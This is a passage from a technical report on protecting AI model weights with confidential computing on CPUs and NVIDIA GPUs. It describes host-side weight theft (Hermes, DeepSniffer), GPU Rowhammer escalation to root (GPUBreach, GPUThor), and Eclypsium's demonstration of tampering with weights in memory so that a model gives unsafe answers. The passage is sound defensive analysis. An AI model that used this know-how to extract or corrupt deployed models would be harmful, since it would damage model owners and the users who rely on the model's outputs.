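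OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, and that two independent builds of its toolkit matched across 5,948 files. The matching builds let outsiders check where the toolkit came from, but not whether the hardware can keep the key secret. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an approved chip or from a key an attacker extracted from one. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers to the research on physical attacks.

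## What the host can reach when the accelerator is not protected

Once the KMS releases the data key, a confidential VM can decrypt the weights in memory that the host cannot read. It then has to send them to a GPU, because the main processor would run a large model far too slowly. If the GPU has no protection of its own, the weights leave the TEE unencrypted and the host can read them from then on. A KMS that checks only the processor's report would still release the key.

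### Shared buffers and the bus

Like any other device, the GPU gets its data from the confidential VM through shared pages. An ordinary GPU has no key to decrypt the weights, so the guest's driver has to write them to those pages unencrypted.

The staging buffer is usually much smaller than the model. If it holds 1 GB, the driver fills it 140 times to move the 140 GB model, and to get the whole model the host has to copy each batch before the next one overwrites it. This is easy because the host schedules the VM and can pause it after every batch. The same buffers also carry commands for the GPU and, later, the users' prompts and the model's answers. The host can read or alter any of this data.

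The data travels from the buffer across the PCIe bus, where someone with physical access can record it with a protocol analyser, a test instrument that fits between the card and its slot.

### The card's address windows

The host can read the weights from the GPU's memory while the service runs, so it doesn't need to intercept them in transit. When a server starts, each PCIe card gets one or more ranges of physical addresses, which the card's base address registers define. The processor's reads and writes to these addresses go to the card instead of main memory. On an NVIDIA GPU, one range maps to the control registers, which a driver uses to configure and command the card, and another maps to the card's own memory. On many data-centre cards, this second range covers all of the memory at once, while on others it covers one part at a time and software chooses which part.

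The hypervisor gives a GPU to a VM by adding the GPU's address ranges to the guest's address map. Nothing on an ordinary card stops the hypervisor from using those ranges too. AMD's Reverse Map Table doesn't prevent this, because it protects pages of main memory, not memory on the card.

The host can use the control registers to direct the GPU's copy engines, which move data by DMA faster than the host can read it through the window. If the 140 GB model is split evenly between two GPUs, each holds 70 GB, which a 63 GB/s link could carry in just over a second. The host can also change the weights by writing to the card's memory.

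### Debugging tools, counters and leftover data

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could use an accelerator's debugging and measurement features to get around the protected boundary. A memory dump gives the attacker the weights directly. Performance counters, which help programmers find out why a program is slow, record totals such as the number of memory reads. These totals differ between kinds of layer, so they can reveal a model's architecture, though they don't contain its weights. Since 2019, NVIDIA's drivers have by default let only administrators read the counters. This protects users from each other but not from a host that can reach the control registers.

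Data can also stay in a GPU after the program that used it has finished. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed this in LeftoverLocals (2024) for local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU's cores. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs. On one AMD card, another program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data for each question to a 7-billion-parameter language model, enough to reconstruct the answer. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

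A driver can prevent such leaks by clearing memory before it passes to the next user. However, a hostile host can stop a VM before the guest's driver has cleared anything, then attach the card to a VM the host controls. The data that the new VM can read then depends on what the card itself erases when it resets.

### DeepSniffer and Hermes

Two experiments from before GPUs supported confidential computing show how much an observer could recover. In DeepSniffer (2020), Xing Hu and colleagues tried to learn a network's architecture without reading its weights or having prior knowledge of it. They assumed the attacker could observe how long each GPU operation takes and how much data it reads and writes.

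A single operation is hard to identify from these clues because caches and software optimisations distort them. The order of layers helps, since some sequences are much more common than others. The attack therefore worked much like speech recognition, which identifies words from a noisy series of sounds. It used a neural network, trained on traces from known models, to turn a new trace into a sequence of layers. Further steps estimated the layers' connections and sizes.

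The team tested the architecture DeepSniffer had recovered by using it to attack the original model. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can develop misleading images on a substitute network and then try them on the real one. These attacks succeeded 14.6% to 25.5% of the time with substitutes of unrelated architectures, and 75.9% of the time with the recovered architecture, even though the attacker still didn't have the original model's weights.

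The Hermes attack (Yuankun Zhu and colleagues, 2021) recovered the weights as well, using a snooping device to record PCIe traffic. The traffic was unencrypted but hard to interpret, because NVIDIA's software is closed-source, its command formats were undocumented, and the recording held millions of packets, many out of order. The researchers first ran known models on the same type of GPU to work out what the commands looked like. They then recorded a victim model as it processed a single image, put the packets in order, and rebuilt the network from the commands and data.

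The Hermes team did this for three small image-recognition networks on three NVIDIA gaming cards. On a test set of 10,000 images, the stolen models were exactly as accurate as the originals. The networks were tiny by current standards, but stealing a larger model mainly requires a longer recording. The attack is also easier for a host that controls the hypervisor, because it can read the staging buffer without attaching anything to the bus.

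An ordinary GPU still receives its data unencrypted, so the Hermes attack still works on it. NVIDIA's protected mode prevents the attack by encrypting the data before it reaches the staging buffer, and newer versions of PCIe can encrypt the link itself. The DeepSniffer attack is harder to prevent completely. A protected GPU can switch off its counters, but encryption hides only the content of a transfer, so an observer can still see its timing and size. For most owners, losing only the architecture is less serious than losing the weights, because the thief still has to pay for training.

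### Attaching an ordinary accelerator to a TEE

Many accelerators have no confidential computing features. For these, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two fallback methods that make the accelerator an extension of a TEE on the main processor.

One approach is to have the processor or hypervisor restrict access to the accelerator. For example, only code running on the processor cores assigned to the TEE may use it. The rules can also restrict who reads certain memory, so that the TEE writes inputs to a region of the accelerator's memory that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes its results to a region that only the TEE can read.

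The other approach is to treat the whole VM as the TEE, so that any attached accelerator is inside the boundary by definition. This needs no special rules, but an attacker could then exploit any service in the guest's operating system.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight" because data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, and they mention certain side-channel attacks as a risk. This seems too mild, because their own threat model gives the attacker control of everything outside the TEE, and such an attacker can read the data on the bus, as the Hermes team did. Even if the accelerator is described as part of the VM, an ordinary card used with SEV-SNP or TDX still has address windows that the hypervisor can use.

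The approach makes more sense if the owner trusts the hypervisor and mainly wants to keep out other customers and the provider's ordinary staff. The hypervisor can then keep the address windows closed to everyone else. To protect against other attackers too, Pattern Labs and Anthropic would add memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator, and a way to disable its debugging features. An accelerator with all three would have most of what it needs to be a TEE itself.

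### Attacks from the GPU on the host

An attacker can also use an ordinary GPU to break into the machine it is attached to. Researchers at the University of Toronto have shown this with Rowhammer, an attack first developed against processor memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and a bit flips if its cell loses enough charge before the chip next refreshes it. The attacker needs to run a program on the GPU but doesn't need special permissions.

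In 2025, *GPUHammer* produced the first such bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) then used bit flips to take control of the GPU. A GPU keeps its page tables, which determine what memory each program can access, in the same memory as users' data. If a flipped bit makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to another page table, the attacker's program can rewrite that table and reach everything in the GPU's memory. The team extracted secret keys from an encryption library, and a language model's weights from a GPU that the attacker and victim took turns using.

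The researchers then moved from the GPU to the main processor. The NVIDIA driver runs with the privileges of the operating system's kernel and trusts some data structures that the GPU can write to. By corrupting these, the researchers made the driver write to kernel memory and gained root (full administrator) access. This worked even when the IOMMU, which restricts each device to certain memory addresses, was on. GPUBreach required error correction to be off, which was the default at two cloud companies the researchers checked.

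### How GPUThor got past error correction

NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that it was not enough. Memory chips look for rows that are read unusually often and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also read decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy as intensively as the rows used to cause bit flips. GPUThor accesses those rows 6.6 times as intensively. With error correction off, the team measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card, compared with 16 in GPUHammer.

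The error correction on these cards adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it can miscorrect three. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so three flips can leave the data one bit away from a different valid pattern. The hardware then flips a fourth bit to match that pattern and reports a successful correction.

A test attack on four memory banks of an A6000 with error correction on produced 94 double errors, which the card detected but could not repair, and one silent triple error. An attacker could use both kinds. The GPU stops every program about 10 milliseconds after a double error, and until then the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

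The team used the silent error to gain root access to the host even with the IOMMU on. Double errors left too little time for that method, so the attack succeeded only with the IOMMU off, a common default on Ubuntu. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final attack took under two minutes. The result with the IOMMU on depends on one triple error on one card, and an attacker with a less vulnerable card might have to search for much longer.

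| GPU | Use | Memory | Bits flipped? | Root access with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | workstation | GDDR6 | yes | yes |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | workstation | GDDR6 | yes | not tested |
| A10, L4, L40 | data centre | GDDR6 | no | no flips to use |
| A30 | data centre | HBM2 | no | no flips to use |

The GPUThor paper demonstrates root access despite error correction on only one of the four workstation models, the A6000. The team rented the other three from a cloud company that did not let them turn error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) nonetheless reports root access despite error correction on all four.

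No data-centre GPU has had confirmed bit flips, but cloud companies do rent out the affected workstation cards. The GPUHammer team found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also reports none on the HBM2e devices tested with GPUThor's patterns. Lin and colleagues argue that triple errors would still defeat the A100's error correction, since it is of the same type, but an attacker would first have to cause them. The GPUThor tests did not include the H100 or the newer Blackwell GPUs. It is too early to call these GPUs immune, because the team suspects that some of the cards without flips only need a more sophisticated pattern.

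According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, NVIDIA now advises combining error correction with the IOMMU and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA also recommends data-centre products where security matters more. Updating the driver does not fix the problem. The researchers call for stronger error correction and for memory that counts how often each row is accessed, both of which need new hardware.

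These demonstrations used ordinary machines, but similar attacks might work against a confidential VM with an ordinary GPU attached. The NVIDIA driver runs inside the VM and probably trusts the same data structures, so a malicious program on the GPU might be able to take over the guest's kernel, which can read all the VM's private memory. A hostile host would not need Rowhammer, because it can write to the card's memory and the shared buffers directly. Attaching an unprotected GPU could therefore expose data that the VM never sends to it.

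### Changing a model instead of stealing it

An attacker who can write to a GPU's memory can also change a model's behaviour. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration of this in partnership with NVIDIA. Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

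Eclypsium defines the compromised part as any component with enough privileges to alter a model after it is loaded. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices as possible entry points. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

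*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, in one example, the researchers altered the model's weights, which affected its answers. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, says such changes could produce faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium also warns of subtler changes. A model that writes code could, for instance, become more likely to choose an unsafe software library or to weaken checks on security certificates.

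Owners often verify a model by checking a signature or hash when they load it. This check covers the file but not the copy in memory that produces the answers, a weakness Eclypsium calls an "integrity gap". The same weakness applies to system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

Tampering can require much less access than theft. Stealing the example model requires removing at least 35 GB of data or getting its key, but damaging it may require changing only one bit. In the 16-bit number format FP16, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A weight that large can overwhelm the network's other calculations. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that GPUHammer reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% by flipping a single bit. Users would quickly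 notice such a drop. A change that affects only certain answers is harder to make, because the attacker has to know which weights to alter, but it could go unnoticed for much longer.

Whether confidential computing would prevent an attack like Eclypsium's depends on which component the attacker controls and where the weights are at the time:

| What the attacker does | Confidential VM with an ordinary GPU | Confidential VM with a protected GPU |
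|---|---|---|
| Changes weights in the VM's memory from the hypervisor | blocked | blocked |
| Copies weights from GPU memory through the host | **possible** | blocked |
| Changes weights in GPU memory through the host | **possible** | blocked |
| Changes weights after taking over the guest's kernel or driver | **possible** | **possible** |

The entries marked "blocked" assume that the hardware protection holds. The attack in the last row remains possible because the guest's kernel and driver are inside the protected area. Attestation may not reveal the takeover, as with other changes to running software.

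An owner could check for tampering by periodically hashing the weights in GPU memory, but an attacker who controls the program that computes the hash could make it return the expected value. The attacker could also change the code that uses the weights instead of the weights themselves. GPUBreach (Lin et al.) changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, and reduced the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights.

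## How a GPU builds its own protected area

Researchers designed ways to protect programs on a GPU from the host machine before anyone sold a GPU with that protection. Graviton (2018) changed the command processor, the part of a GPU that receives work from the driver, to block the host from accessing a protected program's memory. HIX (2019) left the GPU unchanged and altered its connection to the main processor so that a hostile operating system couldn't take over the GPU's address windows.

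Gu and colleagues explain why neither design could be used on commercial GPUs. NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, so Graviton's designers could test their changes only in emulation. HIX did not protect against someone who taps the PCIe bus or the GPU's memory. Other teams tried to protect GPU computations without new hardware. SAGE (2023), for example, used an Intel SGX enclave to check what a GPU was running, and Honeycomb (2023) analysed GPU programs before loading them. But only the manufacturer could build the protection into the chip.

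NVIDIA's graphics chips could already reserve an area of memory for decoded films to prevent copying. NVIDIA adapted this feature for its Ampere generation, but the result hid only data, not code, and did not stop tampering with either. The next generation, Hopper, added the missing hardware. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), dates early access to GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) to July 2023 and general release to February 2024.

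GPU-CC works only with a confidential VM on the main processor. According to the white paper, the VM must use Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and the SEV-SNP version of SEV is recommended but not required. Model owners using AMD processors should treat SEV-SNP as required, because older versions of SEV let the hypervisor swap and replay encrypted pages.

### The four kinds of security engine

A few small controllers and data movers inside the GPU enforce GPU-CC. NVIDIA has published little about them, so Gu and colleagues worked out what each one does by monitoring NVIDIA's open-source drivers and comparing the results with the company's patents.

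The Foundation Security Processor starts first. It checks the signature on the next controller's firmware before letting that controller run.

The GPU System Processor sets up the GPU's hardware, allocates its resources and carries out requests from the kernel-mode driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the guest's kernel. It also negotiates the encryption keys with that driver.

The Secure Processor, or SEC2, appears to create the protected memory area and sign the attestation report. It also checks commands from the driver and erases memory that programs have finished with. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it, so it sends some signals to the driver unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it this way.

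The copy engines move data in and out of the GPU. They encrypt what leaves protected memory, and they decrypt and check what enters it.

This division of work is partly uncertain. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said that the Foundation Security Processor turns on GPU-CC and handles attestation, but in NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues say the difference doesn't affect security because a customer has to trust both engines anyway, but anyone looking for flaws needs to know which firmware to examine.

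### From reset to a running GPU

The host can change the GPU-CC setting, which is stored in a small memory chip on the card. A change takes effect only when the GPU resets, and the reset deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory. The host therefore can't switch the protection off while the weights are in that memory. If it switches the protection off before the weights are loaded, the attestation report shows this.

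After a reset, the GPU starts in this order:

1. The Foundation Security Processor runs code that is permanently built into the chip. This code checks the signature on the processor's updatable firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that also checks it.
2. The driver in the confidential VM places the GPU System Processor's firmware in shared memory. It then sends the Foundation Security Processor the address, along with the firmware's hashes, public keys and signatures.
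3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part of this firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature and starts it.
4. That first part copies the main management program into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the session keys.
6. Software in the VM checks the GPU's attestation report, and the GPU can then accept work.

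The host can change the firmware while it is in shared memory, but the GPU makes its own copy before checking the signature, so it won't run an altered version. The host can also read the firmware, but it contains none of the customer's secrets. NVIDIA signed the older versions too, so a valid signature doesn't show that the firmware is up to date. The customer still has to check the version number in the attestation report.

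### One shared secret and 44 keys

In step 5, the driver and the GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up encrypted sessions with them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, they agree on their secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a, where g is a public value. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Each side can then compute the same result:

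(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab)

The host carries both messages but cannot practically compute g^(ab) from them. It could try to run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then read everything that passes between them. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign the exchange with a key that the driver can trace to the manufacturer.

Gu and colleagues list the 44 session keys that an H100 and its driver derive from this secret:

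| Engine | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | management commands and replies | 2 |
| GPU System Processor | memory transfers to and from the driver | 2 |
| GPU System Processor | two kinds of memory-fault report | 2 |
| SEC2 | data and commands, with separate keys for applications and the kernel | 4 |
| SEC2 | commands to erase memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels | 32 |
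| **Total** | | **44** |

Most of these channels have a separate key for each direction. With a shared key, the host might be able to send one of the driver's own messages back to the driver as if it came from the GPU.

Separate keys for applications and the kernel protect the GPU from a compromised program inside the VM. Applications run work on the GPU through NVIDIA's CUDA software, which receives only the application-level keys. An attacker who takes over an application can read and forge that application's traffic, but can't forge the kernel's instructions, such as those that change the GPU's page tables.

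Separate keys also make it easier to avoid reusing an AES-GCM nonce, because each engine can count its own messages without coordinating with the others. However, several channels on one copy engine can share a key while keeping separate counts, so their nonces must come from ranges that don't overlap.

This separation doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel. The kernel-mode driver holds the shared secret, so the attacker can derive all 44 keys.

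### When a key lasts too long

The session keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets, but a model may run for weeks before that happens. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver could not yet replace keys during a session on Blackwell GPUs, or on Hopper machines that give all eight GPUs to one VM. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could collect the encrypted traffic on these Hopper machines and try to break the key.

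The risk is very small for a normal service. A service that sends 1 TB a day under a single key for 30 days encrypts about 1.9 trillion blocks of 16 bytes. By the formula n²/2¹²⁹ given earlier for AES-GCM, an observer's advantage in telling this traffic from random data is about 5 in 10¹⁵.

Running out of nonces is a more practical problem, because transfers then fail and the application crashes. The white paper gives a limit of about 2⁹⁶ nonces per key, which would last over two trillion years at a billion messages per second. But NVIDIA lists exhausted nonces as a known issue, so the part of the nonce that counts messages is probably much shorter than 96 bits. The rest may identify the channel. If the driver can't replace the key, the owner has to restart the VM and reload the weights.

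### The compute protected region

GPU-CC reserves most of the GPU's memory as the compute protected region. The weights, prompts and intermediate results stay there unencrypted while the model runs. GPU-CC leaves a small part of the memory unprotected for exchanging encrypted data with the outside.

The host can't read or write the protected region over PCIe. The GPU's compute engines do the model's arithmetic, and once one of them has accessed protected memory, any attempt to access unprotected memory causes a fault. This stops a faulty or malicious GPU program from writing the weights where the host can read them. Data can leave the protected region only through an engine that encrypts it first, such as a copy engine.

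This arrangement uses little memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a fixed reservation of 700 MB on a B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, leaving 183 GB usable. The 140 GB model from the earlier example would fit on one such GPU.

The wipe at reset also stops a hostile host from recovering leftover data by attaching the card to its own VM. SEC2 finishes the wipe before the memory becomes visible on the bus again.

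NVIDIA also closes other routes to the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that GPU-CC disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. It also switches off the performance counters, which attacks such as DeepSniffer could use to infer a model's architecture.

Developers who need the counters can choose a separate developer mode, which keeps the encryption on but makes the counters available. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in developer mode is already marked as ready for work, whereas a GPU in full protected mode accepts no work until software marks it as ready, normally after attestation. A program that skips attestation would therefore run in developer mode with the counters exposed. Customers who check attestation are protected because it fails in developer mode.

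### What the host can still see in the registers

The host reaches the GPU's control registers through an address window called BAR0. In protected mode, a firewall called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of these registers from the host, but some have to stay visible because the host still manages the hardware. For instance, Asad and Grunseid turned GPU-CC on and off through a register in this window.

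Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100. The window covers 16 MB, and their program read it in steps of 4 bytes, for a total of 4,194,304 reads in each mode:

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is good evidence that the firewall works broadly as NVIDIA describes. The zeros also hide the register layout, because an attacker can't tell a blocked register from an unused address.

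The remaining 1,042 fields are harder to judge because NVIDIA hasn't published what they do. Some may report only harmless information, such as the card's model or temperature. The researchers found one value that the host can see through this window, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU records a memory fault. They consider it low risk because such faults are rare.

The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can write to. That matters more than which ones it can read, because writing to a register might change how the GPU behaves. Even a register that returns zero when read might accept writes. Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why managing the GPU requires them.

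### Does Blackwell encrypt its memory?

Hopper does not encrypt the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside its package, so the weights are unencrypted there, as they are in the caches and the cores that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA relies on the package to stop an attacker from inserting a device between the GPU and the HBM, and its threat model excludes attacks that open the package.

A confidential VM's memory has both access checks and encryption, so an attacker who gets past the checks may still find only ciphertext. Hopper's HBM has only access checks, so if a flaw in the firewall let the host read the compute protected region, the host would get the weights in plaintext. This makes the unexplained registers more important.

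Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100, one of the first Blackwell GPUs, introduces HBM encryption, but they could not test this because they had no access to a B100 in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid, who did test Blackwell, say in their introduction that model weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But their list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, the command channel and the NVLink connections between GPUs.

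*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how a model is laid out in GPU memory, contradicts the claim. It says that both Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM but leave the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting every memory access would slow the GPU too much.

NVIDIA's documents support *CloakLM*. The white paper's August 2025 edition, which added Blackwell, describes encryption between GPUs and a new way to encrypt the PCIe connection, but doesn't mention HBM encryption. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month state that a different product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts traffic to its external video memory, but they don't state this about the B200.

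This difference makes sense because the RTX card's memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where the wiring is easier to tap. It also shows that NVIDIA can encrypt GPU memory and mentions it when it does. The B200 therefore almost certainly leaves its HBM unencrypted, although NVIDIA hasn't stated this in these documents. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode hardly slowed the B200's arithmetic. That fits this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because dedicated hardware might encrypt memory without a noticeable delay.

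NVIDIA's broader description in *What Is Confidential Computing?* may have added to the confusion by saying that the technology encrypts code, models and data "in use". That is misleading for a GPU, which has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them.

### From Blackwell to Vera Rubin

Blackwell's main security changes are therefore in its connections to other chips. It can encrypt traffic between GPUs, which Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not. It also supports direct, encrypted access to a confidential VM's memory, if the processor and software support it too.

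These features took time to reach customers. NVIDIA's August 2025 release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. By mid-2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted connections. The start-up process may also be changing. On Hopper, the Foundation Security Processor starts the GPU System Processor, but Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can do this on Blackwell.

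Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack. The NVL72 system combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. In its technical account of the platform, NVIDIA says the processors, the GPUs and their connections form a single TEE. It lists encryption for PCIe, the links between GPUs, and the links joining the Vera processors to the GPUs and to each other.

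| Where the data is | Hopper H100 | Blackwell B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | plain | plain | plain | plain |
| GPU memory | plain | almost certainly plain | encrypted | no encryption listed |
| PCIe transfers | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | plain in eight-GPU mode | encrypted | none | encrypted |

NVIDIA calls the Vera Rubin environment "fully encrypted", but the encryption it lists covers only data in transit between chips. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the GPUs also encrypt their HBM.

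Vera Rubin also makes the customer depend on one company to vouch for the whole system. With an H100, Intel or AMD vouches for the processor and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU. In an NVL72 rack, NVIDIA makes both and supplies the reference values for checking them. This should make it easier to prove that the processor and GPUs belong to the same machine, which an H100's report can't show.

### How much outsiders can check

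Gu and colleagues argue that GPU-CC is hard to assess because NVIDIA hasn't published full specifications, most of the software is closed, and the system is very complex. It is complex partly because existing programs run on it without changes, so NVIDIA had to add protection separately to many older ways of moving data.

NVIDIA has published more than this criticism may suggest. The white paper states which attacks are in scope and explains how the encryption detects altered or replayed messages. The release notes list several limitations, including the lack of key replacement. NVIDIA has also open-sourced its kernel-mode driver and local attestation tool. Without that code, Gu and colleagues could hardly have identified the 44 keys or followed the start-up sequence.

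But most of what enforces the protection remains closed. Outsiders can't read the firmware that checks signatures, sets up the protected region and wipes the memory. The part of CUDA that runs inside applications is closed too, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects weights on their way to the GPU. The white paper, which describes itself as a high-level overview, doesn't fill these gaps. It also says that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but the researchers found some unencrypted control information on the driver path.

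Firmware can be secure or insecure whether its code is open or closed. Google's security teams published reviews of AMD's Secure Processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023, yet outside researchers have since found serious flaws in both companies' designs. If GPU-CC has fewer known breaks, that may partly be because it is harder to study.

A model owner can learn from the published material what GPU-CC is supposed to protect, but cannot confirm that it does so. Without releasing its firmware, NVIDIA could narrow this gap by documenting the 1,042 visible registers, saying which ones the host can write to, and stating for each GPU whether its memory is encrypted.

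## The driver path between the virtual machine and the GPU

A confidential VM keeps the weights in memory that the host can't read, and a GPU in protected mode does the same. To get from the VM to the GPU, the weights have to pass through shared memory that the host controls. NVIDIA's driver manages this transfer from inside the VM. The driver path consists of the driver, the shared memory and the PCIe bus.

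### Why the driver is the weak point

The driver is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Its kernel-mode part runs with the privileges of the guest's kernel, so it can read all of the VM's private memory. It also holds the secret that it and the GPU use to derive their session keys. An attacker who takes over the driver doesn't have to break any encryption, because the processor decrypts private memory for the guest's kernel.

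Commands, replies, fault reports and completion signals all pass through shared pages, so the driver also has to read a lot of data that the host can change at any moment. Asad and colleagues say a hostile hypervisor can control the guest's I/O devices, so the driver can't assume at first that it is talking to a real GPU.

Some of this communication happens before anyone has checked the GPU's firmware. In the start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues traced, the driver and the GPU agree on keys before attestation, which only determines whether the GPU may accept work. Asad and Grunseid, however, write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

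Device drivers were traditionally written for the usual Linux threat model, which, as Reshetova and Bilbao describe it, trusts the hardware and firmware and expects attacks from ordinary programs. Such a driver checks what programs ask for but may accept whatever the device returns. In January 2023, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list explained that confidential guests would no longer trust the hypervisor. One reply called this "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic it was, given all the other ways a hypervisor can interfere with a guest. David Alan Gilbert, an engineer at Red Hat, answered that early designs had been easy to defeat but that TDX and SEV-SNP leave the hypervisor much less to interfere with. This makes the remaining routes, including the device interfaces, more attractive to an attacker.

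According to Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues, in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy*, TDX, Intel's processor hardware protection, does not by itself protect a guest from attacks through the interfaces it uses to communicate with the host, so the guest's own software has to handle hostile input safely. Intel lists "non-robust device drivers" as a separate threat in its security specification for Linux guests.

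In slides for the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, Intel counted 198 start-up functions that read input from the host, at 5,198 places in the code, in one version of the Linux kernel. Intel's main remedy was a filter that lets a VM load only approved drivers, but a VM that runs a model on a GPU has to approve the GPU driver. NVIDIA distributes its driver separately from the Linux kernel, so Intel's counts don't include that driver's code.

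### One block of weights on its way to the GPU

Suppose the owner of the 140 GB model has split the encrypted file into 1 MB pieces. The confidential VM fetches a piece and decrypts it in private memory with the data key from the KMS. It can't simply forward the original encrypted piece, because the GPU doesn't have the data key. The VM therefore encrypts the weights again for the trip:

1. NVIDIA's CUDA software, which runs inside the application, encrypts the 1 MB with AES-GCM. It uses a session key that it shares with one of the GPU's copy engines. This produces 1 MB of ciphertext and a 16-byte authentication tag.
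2. The software puts the ciphertext and the tag in the staging buffer, which is in shared memory.
3. It tells the copy engine where to find them.
4. The copy engine reads the ciphertext across the PCIe bus by DMA.
5. The copy engine decrypts the weights into the compute protected region and checks the tag.
6. It sends back a completion signal, and the software can reuse the buffer for the next piece.

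The whole model takes 140,000 such transfers. Gu and colleagues inferred part of this sequence because they could observe the keys and the encryption calls but not everything CUDA does with them.

The authentication tag lets the copy engine detect changes. It works like a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. If C_1 to C_n are the 16-byte blocks of ciphertext, the tag is

T = E_K(N, 1) ⊕ (A·H^(n+2) ⊕ C_1·H^(n+1) ⊕ … ⊕ C_n·H² ⊕ L·H)

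H is a secret value computed from the key, N is the nonce, and L records the lengths. A is additional data that the sender leaves unencrypted but wants to protect from changes. The multiplication follows special rules that keep every result at 16 bytes. If the host changes one block of ciphertext, the sum changes by an amount that depends on H, which the host doesn't know. For a 1 MB piece, which has 62,500 blocks, the chance that a forgery passes the check is below one in 10³³.

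The tag alone wouldn't stop the host from resending an old piece, since the old tag was valid. The nonce prevents this because it comes from a separate count for each channel and direction, which both ends keep and increase after every message. If the host resends piece 7 when piece 8 is due, the GPU computes the tag with the nonce for piece 8, and the result doesn't match the tag sent with piece 7.

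| What the host does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reads a piece in the staging buffer | it sees ciphertext, the size and the time of the transfer |
| Changes one bit | the tag doesn't match |
| Sends an old piece again | the count has moved on, so the tag doesn't match |
| Swaps two pieces | the counts are wrong, so the tags don't match |
| Sends a piece to a different copy engine | that engine has a different key, so the tag doesn't match |
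| Throws a piece away | the GPU doesn't get it, and the next piece fails because the counts differ |

The host can therefore make a transfer fail, but it could also stop the service by switching off the machine.

### Six paths through shared memory
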